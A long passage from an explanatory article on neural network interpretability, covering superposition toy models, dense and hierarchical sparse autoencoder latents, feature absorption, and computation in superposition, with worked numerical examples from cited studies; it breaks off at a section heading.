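Features for particular words also appear before the last layers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", at the line break before the second line. These features resulted from planning the rhyme several words ahead. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

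### How symbol-like are the middle features?

The J-lens study also tested whether features become all-or-nothing, which is part of what "symbolic" means in the standard picture. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and followed each with a mixture of two countries' embeddings,

(1 − α)e_B + αe_A

where α sets the share of country A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the representation moved gradually from B to A as α increased. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

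This is good evidence of symbol-like behaviour, and the researchers could measure it without the J-lens. But the evidence covers only country names and artificial mixtures that never occur in normal text.

The study also showed that replacing a word's direction can change the model's answer. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction in its middle layers, it answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of concepts into a part made from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part, which typically made up only 6–7% of the representation's variance, put the new answer among the model's top five choices in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

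But these features aren't symbols in the strict sense used by LeCun and colleagues, because related words activate together. After the model read only "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Only about six words were present in the lens at a time when the model read a list of unrelated words, but when the words belonged to one category, almost all 80 words on the list were present after the model had read the first few. The model was apparently representing the category through its members.

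About 25 J-lens directions were active at once in the middle layers. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, the average direction would have a density of 0.025%, 25 times the average density of the tokens. By this count, features in the middle layers are more abstract than the input but more common. The exact figure depends on how the researchers define an active direction, and several directions can represent one concept.

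Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) opens by comparing these representations to the thoughts that people can describe and control. It takes no position on whether the models have subjective experience, and it doesn't claim that they reproduce all the structure that global workspace theory, a theory of conscious access, attributes to the brain. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the researchers expect it to miss some of the model's internal reasoning.

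A model can also use a property without a word for it appearing in the lens. For example, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events happened. Suppressing the strongest J-lens directions greatly reduced accuracy on questions that needed two steps of reasoning, but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment.

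The J-lens directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations at every depth. Most of the features that sparse autoencoders found lay outside these directions and were mainly low-level features for grammar and bookkeeping. The middle layers therefore keep the low-level features and add abstract ones.

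## How does one layer carry dense and sparse features together?

A layer that keeps common grammar features and adds many rare topic features has to fit both into the same list of numbers. Superposition makes this possible by letting the features' directions overlap. Overlap causes errors mainly when both features are active at once, so it causes many more errors for dense features than for sparse ones.

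### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress artificial data. Each input is a list x of n feature values. A feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so p is its density. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to rebuild x:

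h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the weight table W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. For a single feature, the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ ).

The first term recovers the feature. The sum is interference from the other features, and a feature whose direction is perpendicular to Wᵢ adds nothing to it. Training lowers the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assign to feature i.

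Without the ReLU, the best network stores the m most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are dense, but starts to store extra features in overlapping directions as the features become sparser.

With five features and two dimensions, for example, the network stores only two features when all five are dense. When all five are equally important and have a density of 5%, it stores all of them, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

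Suppose the five directions have length 1 and there is no bias. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its two neighbours in the pentagon each receive cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two receive cos 144° ≈ −0.81. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero, which is the correct output for an inactive feature. A slightly negative bias reduces the positive errors too, and the trained networks use slightly longer directions to offset the bias's effect on the active feature.

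The scheme fails when several features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, their outputs are only 0.19 each, while the output for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, is 0.62. Two or more of the five features are active on 2.3% of inputs at a density of 5%, and on 81% of inputs at a density of 50%.

### The cost of sharing a direction

The smallest version of the problem has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and always output the average value of the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With opposite directions, both outputs are exactly right if only one feature is active, but if both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values.

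The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the two errors add up to 1/3 on average. If the features are independent, with densities p and q, both are active on a fraction pq of inputs, so the expected error from sharing is pq/3. Dropping a feature with density p gives an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. The table compares the expected errors from sharing and dropping for features of equal density and importance.

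| Density of both features | Cost of dropping one | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing is cheaper below a density of about 57%. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch between the two arrangements in trained networks.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions for three equally important features, one with a density of 50% and two with a density of 1%. If the dense feature shares a dimension with a sparse one, the loss is 0.5 × 0.01 / 3 ≈ 0.0017, which is 50 times the loss if the two sparse features share. The best arrangement therefore gives the dense feature its own dimension.

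The pentagon changes in the same way when the density of one feature changes. The other directions move away from that feature as it gets denser and closer to it as it gets sparser. Below a certain density, the network drops the feature and stores the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

### Independence and importance

The calculation assumes that features occur independently, but real features often don't. If two features with a density of 1% always occurred together, sharing would cause 100 times as much error as in the table, about the same as dropping one of them. If they never occurred together, sharing would cause no error. In further experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to give correlated features perpendicular directions. When there are too few dimensions for that, they may merge two correlated features into one direction that represents their combined strength.

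Importance can also change the outcome. If the dense feature in the example has an importance of 1 and a rare one has 0.1, dropping the rare feature raises the loss less than pairing it with the dense one. In a real network, nobody knows these importances in advance.

Most of the experiments also gave all features the same density, and these networks only had to copy their input. Whether a layer can also compute with overlapping features is a separate question. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

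### Dense latents in Gemma 2 2B

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined the most frequently active latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. They mainly used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. These SAEs have about 16,000 latents per layer.

Most dense latents came in opposite pairs. Each latent in an SAE has one direction for reading its strength from the representation and another for rebuilding that representation. Sun and colleagues compared each latent with all the others, multiplied the cosine similarity of the reading directions by that of the rebuilding directions, and took the highest product as the latent's score. If both similarities are −0.95, the score is about 0.90. Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30%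 of tokens, scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 Small and in two types of SAE.

These pairs resemble the opposite pairs in the toy model, but they may have a different cause. In the toy model, two separate features share a line. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs two latents to describe a single quantity that varies in both directions, such as how early or late a token is in a sentence.

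To find out whether dense latents come from the model or from the SAE's training, Sun and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained an SAE on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, layer 25, and identified its dense latents.
2. They removed the part of every representation that lay in the subspace spanned by those latents.
3. They trained a new SAE on what was left.
4. For comparison, they repeated steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

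The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE still learned many. This held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs with different random starting weights recovered the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. The subspace is therefore more reliable evidence about the model than any one dense latent.

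### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted some of the dense latents into six types, using an automatic test for each.

| Type | What it represents | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4, ignoring sign |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text, which differs between texts | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |
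| Nullspace | Parts of the representation that barely affect which token comes next | More than 0.2 of the reading direction lies in the ten directions that W_U uses least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word type predicts the latent's activity with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
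| Principal component | The direction in which representations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The context-binding latents are the most surprising, because their meanings seem to change from text to text. In one text, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about casinos, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the first latent was active on healthcare and its opposite on press conferences.

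Sun and colleagues strengthened one side of such a pair while the model continued a text. They then showed another language model examples for each side from that text and asked which set the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest results, the answer was "unclear" in only 2–5% of cases, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. This difference suggests that such a direction tracks which idea is current, though it could also represent something general that is hard to describe.

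The nullspace latents affect how confident the model is. Before W_U turns the final representation into scores for each token, the model rescales it to a standard size. If the useful part has length 3 and the part W_U barely uses has length 4, the total length is 5, and rescaling it to 1 shrinks the useful part to 0.6. Without the other part, the useful part would have length 1, so the scores would be further apart and the prediction more certain. Removing one pair of these latents from Gemma 2 2B made its predictions more certain, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the rescaling fixed. About 40% of the dense latents in layer 25 were nullspace latents, but some of these had little effect on certainty.

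An SAE might also learn dense latents simply because a few directions contain much of the variation in the activations. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo et al., 2025) reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variation. A later study found that this explains only a little, since one pair of dense latents matched the first principal component but the others did not lie mainly within the span of the top five.

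Different types of dense latents appear at different depths. Latents for meaningful words and for position in a sentence or paragraph are most common in early layers, although latents for position in the whole text occur throughout the network. Context-binding latents appear in the middle layers. Alphabet latents appear only in the last layer, where the model predicts the next token.

The dense subspace also changes with depth. Layers 0–4 share one subspace, layers 10–22 share another, and the last few layers differ sharply from both. But the fraction of dense latents stays about the same from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers. This doesn't fit the idea that dense features give way to sparse ones with depth, though the fraction describes only the most active latents, not the median latent.

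### Are dense latents artefacts?

Researchers have often treated dense latents as noise, partly because an SAE's training does little to prevent them. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith (2025), in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, point out that the usual sparsity penalty depends only on how many latents are active on the average token. For example, 100 latents each active on 1% of tokens receive the same penalty as one active on 50.5% and 99 active on 0.5%. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage a dense latent that improves the SAE's reconstruction.

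They added a penalty on the squared density of each latent, which in this example is about 26 times higher for the second arrangement. They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model. The penalty largely eliminated dense latents and made the copies only slightly worse. In their automatic tests, denser latents tended to be harder to interpret.

A model may have dense features even if an SAE can work without dense latents, because the SAE may represent one dense direction with several rarer latents. A reader raised this objection in the comments on the post, and the authors replied that it was plausible.

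Allowing too few active latents causes a different problem. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial data from 50 correlated features with densities from 34.5% down to 5%, so that 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active latents mixed correlated features together, especially in the latents for the densest features. Its reconstruction error was still lower than the correct dictionary's under the same limit (2.73 against 4.88), so training favours the wrong dictionary. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents.

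Some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B could therefore be mixtures. But high density alone is not a sign of error. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed 11 active latents, their SAE recovered all the features correctly, including those active on about a third of inputs.

The retraining experiment rules out that SAEs produce dense latents regardless of the data, but some dense latents could still be mixtures of sparse features, because removing a subspace also removes any sparse features that an SAE could have blended within it. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy combinations of sparse features, and they explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

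Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) provides some support from a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes the ten densest features in the 30-million-feature replacement for the model's MLPs that Lindsey and colleagues had used to trace the Dallas example. Six had plausible interpretations, and many were low-level features for grammar or for how text splits into tokens. They didn't form opposite pairs, but they need not have the same geometry as SAE features, because the replacement describes what the MLPs compute, while an SAE describes what a layer contains. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

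The retraining experiment covers just the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, the only one with dense alphabet latents. None of these studies repeated it on the middle layers, where the context-binding latents are, or on a larger language model or an image network. The six types also come from Gemma 2 2B alone, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer.

### A small dense subspace

Layer 25 had about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary, based on the 21 dense alphabet latents making up 20% of the total. Together, the dense latents span at most 105 of the 2,304 dimensions that Gemma 2 2B uses for each token, and probably fewer because most come in opposite pairs. Each is active on more than 10% of tokens, so more than ten are active on the average token. The other 16,000 or so latents activate much less often, and their directions have to overlap because there are about seven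 times as many of them as dimensions.

A larger dictionary does not seem to contain many more dense latents. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an SAE with 131,000 latents, fewer than 0.06% of them (fewer than 80) were active very often. This is what you would expect if the dense subspace has a fixed size, but the comparison is rough because the SAEs differ in more than size.

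The best current description of a layer is therefore a small subspace that the model uses on most tokens, plus many directions that it uses rarely. This resembles the toy model's solution for a mixture of dense and sparse features. The toy model also predicts that the rare directions lie mostly outside the dense subspace, but these experiments did not test that prediction.

The dense subspace can contain high-level features. For example, a latent that tracks the main idea of a text is active on more than 10% of tokens, but it depends on many earlier words.

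## Can sparse autoencoders recover a hierarchy of features?

Standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to poorly represent general features that always accompany more specific ones. Every dog is an animal, so an SAE can activate one latent instead of two by letting its "dog" latent represent both features. Newer designs reduce this problem within a single layer, but they don't recover the full set of features even in artificial data where researchers know the true features.

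### Why sparsity conflicts with hierarchy

Suppose 40% of photographs show an animal and half of these show a dog. Let a and d be perpendicular unit vectors. The layer represents a dog as a + d and any other animal as a. The SAE could learn a separate latent for each direction, or it could give the dog latent the direction a + d and keep the animal latent off whenever there is a dog.

| Photograph | Share | Strengths with separate latents | Strengths with a combined dog latent |
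|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 20% | animal 1, dog 1 | dog 1 |
| Other animal | 20% | animal 1 | animal 1 |
| No animal | 60% | none | none |
| **Average total** | | **0.6** | **0.4** |

Both solutions copy the representation perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty separates them, and it favours the second. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They prove that it pays to absorb even a little. If the dog latent takes over a fraction δ of the animal direction, the average total strength is

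p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability of a dog and p₁₀ that of another animal. This falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. The proof lets the combined direction be longer than 1. If every dictionary direction must have length 1, the dog latent needs a strength of √2, and the average total is 0.48, which is still less than 0.6.

Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, it learned all four correctly. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the specific feature's latent absorbed the general feature. Absorption was only partial when the data were less regular. For example, when the general feature varied in strength, its latent often still fired weakly when the specific feature was present.

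Absorption makes general features look rarer than they are. In the photographs, "animal" has a density of 40%, but the animal latent is active on only 20% of them. Absorption can also cause the test that Stecher and colleagues used to miss taxonomic links. The test requires the general latent to be active on most of the specific latent's tokens, but under full absorption the general latent is active on none of them.

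### The first-letter test

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so Chanin and colleagues chose a property that is easy to check: the first letter of a word. They mainly studied public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using prompts that ask the model for a word's first letter. Their test works as follows:

1. Train a probe for each letter on the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE latent, or small group of latents, that best tracks the letter.
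3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents is active.
4. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's choice of the right letter.
5. Count an absorption if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction partly matches the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

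In layer 3, for example, one latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", and a latent for that specific word was active instead. The second latent's direction matched the S probe only about a fifth as well as the first latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers removed that part of its direction, the second latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

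Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs but showed no obvious trend with depth. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues later measured a very high rate, 0.49, in a standard type of SAE with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token.

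The matching condition in step 5 is weak. It requires a cosine similarity above 0.025, and in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, roughly one random direction in nine would pass. The estimated effect on spelling is therefore the more important part of the test. Chanin and colleagues think the metric undercounts absorption, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb the feature. The metric also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

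### Splitting and merging

Larger dictionaries also split features. In one first-layer SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for words starting with uppercase "L". This splitting is fairly harmless because the two latents together cover the category. Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps that are hard to predict.

Bussmann and colleagues saw such gaps appear as they enlarged the dictionary for a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent was active on female words in general, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which now had its own latent.

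Training an SAE to be sparse can also make it combine features that are not in a hierarchy. If colours and shapes vary independently, an SAE can represent a red triangle with one "red triangle" latent instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". So a latent for a combination may not mean that the network itself has combined the parts.

A strong enough penalty can instead merge specific features into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens for a penalty λ on each active latent. Suppose that k related features are active at once, and that each differs from their shared direction by an amount α. One shared latent costs λ and leaves an error of α² per feature, while k separate latents cost kλ. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

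λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With two features and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.5. On artificial data, the formula predicted the boundary to within 15% in all 30 settings tested. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the general direction remains and the specific ones disappear.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to protect general features. It trains several dictionaries at once, each of which contains all the smaller ones. Leaving out an extra term that keeps latents in use, the quantity to minimise is

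Σₘ ‖y − ŷₘ‖²

where ŷₘ is the copy made with only the first m latents. For Gemma 2 2B, they used m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Latents in the smallest dictionary contribute to all five copies, so they have to be useful without the rest.

In the photograph example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the animal latent but not the dog latent. If the animal latent stays on for dogs, this dictionary misses only d, and its average error is 0.2. If the dog latent has absorbed the animal direction, the small dictionary reproduces nothing for dogs, missing both a and d, and its average error is 0.4.

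This protection works only if a boundary between dictionaries separates the two latents. If "animal" and "dog" are both among the first 2,048, every copy can use both, so the nesting doesn't discourage absorption. The order of the latents also doesn't show which specific latent belongs to which general one.

The Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the standard SAE with the same number of latents and the same average number active. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. However, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train.

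Matryoshka SAEs also did well on two tests of whether latents isolate concepts, but these results are now weak evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that SAEs trained for longer could score lower on both tests. At some settings, one of the tests also ranked SAEs in roughly the wrong order when checked against artificial data with known features. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, so the reduction from 0.49 to 0.05 still stands, though that result concerns spelling.

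### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

The hierarchical SAE builds the links between general and specific latents into its architecture. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, start from earlier evidence that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a detail, such as "corgi" as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Their SAE has a top-level dictionary, and each of its latents has a small dictionary of its own. For each token, the SAE does the following:

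1. It activates the 32 strongest top-level latents.
2. For each of these, it projects the representation into a small space of 4 or 8 dimensions.
3. It activates one low-level latent from the dictionary for that space.
4. It adds up the contributions from both levels.

Training also penalises the error when only the top level is used, so that the general latents are meaningful by themselves. The second level adds little computation because the SAE runs only the small dictionaries it needs.

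Muchane and colleagues trained a hierarchical SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents, and one version matched a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. The comparison favors the hierarchical SAE, though, because it can have 64 latents active on a token, 32 at each level, compared with 32 for the standard SAE.

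The hierarchical SAE had less absorption than the standard SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary widened. It also used more similar sets of latents for translations of the same sentence. Between English and French, the sets of eight strongest latents differed by 8.4 latents on average, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE. Sets with no overlap would differ by 16.

The main drawback is inflexibility, because the hierarchy has exactly two levels and a general latent can have only one specific latent active at a time. The specific latent under "dog" could therefore represent the breed or the colour, but not both unless one latent covered the combination. Muchane and colleagues still found some low-level latents hard to interpret.

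This SAE would produce a hierarchy from any data, because a low-level latent can never be active without its parent. Only the content of the latents can show whether the hierarchy is real. Some pairs are convincing, such as "US airport" under "airports". But the method also finds pairs that aren't taxonomic, such as "Stanford" under "Bay Area", since Stanford is a place within a region, not a kind of region.

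In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue that it isn't enough for a specific latent to be active only when its parent is. They add a condition on how the two latents contribute to the SAE's reconstruction of its input, and report that their SAE learns hierarchical pairs significantly better than existing SAEs do.

### Matching pursuit

Most SAEs calculate all their latents in one step. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works poorly when concepts at different levels have perpendicular directions but concepts at the same level overlap. The paper's MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. It finds the dictionary direction that best matches the representation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on what is left.

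For example, suppose the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to those for "dog" and "cat", which have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each other. A representation contains "animal" with strength 2 and "dog" with strength 1. Its dot products with the three unit-length directions are 2 for "animal", 1 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat", so a one-step encoder also activates "cat" unless its bias prevents this. Matching pursuit subtracts "animal" first and then "dog", which leaves nothing to activate "cat".

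Costa and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could recover an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts, in which three of the eleven general concepts had three specific ones each. Standard SAEs absorbed the general concepts into the specific ones. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels, but the directions it learned for sibling concepts were too dissimilar. MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarity between siblings when siblings overlapped slightly or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly. On four vision models, it also reconstructed activations more accurately than other SAEs with the same number of active latents.

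However, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs more accurately doesn't necessarily learn better features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested MP-SAE on a much larger artificial problem, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. MP-SAE again produced the most accurate reconstructions, but its latents matched the true features poorly. Packing the features into fewer dimensions made its reconstructions more accurate but its latents worse, apparently because it was using chance overlaps between features to reduce the error.

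The two results can both be right, because the smaller test has the geometry that MP-SAE was built for, while the larger one uses nearly perpendicular random directions at every level. Costa and colleagues warn that the method may work poorly on other kinds of structure. Its simplest form is also slower, because it searches the dictionary again for every active latent.

### Tests with known features

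In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents to recover these features from the activations alone.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an average F1 score that peaked at about 0.88. F1 combines how often a latent is correct when active with the share of cases it detects. Probes given the correct labels reached 0.97 on the most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not fully separate.

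*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for 3,200 non-hierarchical features in 100 dimensions. When the features varied in frequency, three of four types of SAE, including Matryoshka, recovered 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, which activates a fixed number of latents on every input, recovered 43%.

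These results conflict less than they seem to. The F1 score measures how well each latent tracks the feature it matches best. Korznikov and colleagues measured how many of the features had a matching latent. An SAE can have good latents for common features and still miss most of the others. In the first test, the SAE had only 4,096 latents, so with one feature per latent it could have covered at most a quarter of the features.

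Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered in the second test were among the most frequent. A survey of latents could therefore miss many rare features, while absorption makes general features look too rare. These errors bias the measured density in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out or to be equally large in every layer. So a trend in latent density from early to late layers is weak evidence of a trend in the network's features.

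Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models with some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values or kept close to them. These SAEs scored nearly as well as normal ones on automatic tests of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on finding labelled concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). One version was only partly random, since its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which left up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. Even so, good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

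### Parts and wholes across layers

All these SAEs describe one layer at a time, and the hierarchies they target are mostly taxonomic. Researchers can use transcoders to study how later features combine earlier ones. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents at a time. The replacement that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace the Dallas example is a transcoder that spans many layers.

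Each transcoder latent has a direction it reads and a direction it writes. The direct connection between an early latent and a later one is the dot product of the early latent's writing direction and the later latent's reading direction. If an "eye" latent has a strength of 2 and its connection to a "face" latent is 0.4, it adds 0.8 to the face latent's input. This direct connection is the same whatever the network is given as input, although attention and other layers can create indirect connections that vary with the network's input.

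Latents in two layers can be densely connected even if few are active at once. Two layers with 16,000 latents each have 256 million possible connections, and many could be small but nonzero. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Farnik, Lawson and colleagues therefore train SAEs on an MLP's input and output together, with an extra penalty on the connections between their latents. This made the connections much sparser, with little further loss in the model's performance. The connections were also sparser in trained language models than in ones with randomised weights, so the sparsity partly reflects something the models learned.

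Transcoders can still absorb features, because they are also trained to use few latents. If a "dog" latent has absorbed "animal", a map of the connections will seem to show later features depending directly on "dog", even if the network itself uses a general "animal" feature.

Another option is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

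One circuit determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The network therefore represents a general feature separately from a more specific one, and the researchers could tell what each was for.

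However, these transformers need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had not shown that the method scales to large models. The circuits found in these transformers also can't show how an existing model works, since a network with few connections may solve the same task differently.

### Is there a true list of features?

A more basic objection is that a network may have no single correct list of features for an SAE to find. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith accepts that networks represent some properties as directions, but doubts that everything a network does consists of such features and the connections between them. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early. No part of the program represents this as a goal, so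 it would be a mistake to look for a feature corresponding to the tendency.

Patrick Leask and colleagues raised a related problem in 2025 by comparing SAEs of different sizes. According to Bussmann and colleagues' account of this work, only a third of the latents in an SAE twice the size represented new concepts, and the rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller SAE, but more sparsely. Chanin and colleagues mention another experiment, in which a second SAE, trained on the first SAE's dictionary, broke an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If latents can be split in both of these ways, it's unclear which level of detail is the right one.

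Costa and colleagues add that some representations don't assign one direction to each feature. They cite evidence that models represent the days of the week using several dimensions together, and that a network trained to copy sequences used a code that no linear probe could decode.

Bussmann and colleagues reply that splitting and absorption come from a short-sighted training objective, not from fundamental limits. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue similarly from artificial data in which every feature is a direction by design and SAEs still fail. They conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the hypothesis that features are directions. Their claim about SAEs is well supported, but the experiment assumes that features are directions, so it can't be evidence that this is true of real networks. It shows only that an SAE's failures are poor evidence against the hypothesis.

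In the two-feature example, a dictionary with separate "animal" and "dog" directions reconstructs the activations perfectly, and so does one in which "dog" has absorbed "animal". Better reconstruction therefore can't settle the dispute, and researchers have to test what the rest of the network uses. Chanin and colleagues did this by removing only the S direction from the latent for "short", and found that the latent's effect on spelling disappeared. This is good evidence that the model uses "starts with S" separately from the rest of the word, even though the SAE had merged the two.

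## How many combinations of features can one layer compute?

To build wholes from parts, a layer has to combine the features it receives as well as store them. The simplest combination is the AND of two features that are each either present (1) or absent (0). A single ReLU neuron can compute it as

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

which is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. At one neuron per AND, a layer would need 499,500 neurons to cover every pair of 1,000 features. If only a few features are active at once, far fewer neurons are enough, because each neuron can contribute to many ANDs. Researchers call this computation in superposition.

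### Random groups of neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, describe a layer that works this way:

1. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features, all with a weight of 1. The probability that a given feature is in the selection is q.
2. Each neuron has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two of its features are.
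3. To read off the AND of two features, the next layer averages the neurons that receive both.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and q = 0.1, so about 100 neurons receive any given pair. If exactly three features are active, the average readings for a pair are as follows.

| Active features | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both members of the pair and one other | 1.1 | 1 |
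| One member of the pair and two others | 0.2 | 0 |
| Three others | 0.03 | 0 |

The errors come from other active features that happen to feed the same neurons. With s active features and d neurons, the largest average error for an absent AND is (s − 1)q, and random variation around the average has a standard deviation of roughly √((s − 1)/(dq)), or 0.04 here. A cut-off at 0.5 therefore reliably separates present from absent ANDs, and the layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron.

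A smaller q reduces the interference but leaves fewer neurons to average over. Hänni and colleagues balance the two by setting q to log²m/√d, where m is the number of features. The number of neurons needed for an error of ε then grows as log⁸m/ε². For large m, this is much slower than the growth of m²/2, the number needed if each AND has its own neuron. The theorem gives only the growth rate, so it doesn't show that the method saves neurons at practical sizes. At m = 1,000, log⁸m is about 5 million while m²/2 is 500,000, and log⁸m doesn't fall below m²/2 until m is about 10,000.

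### Inputs in superposition

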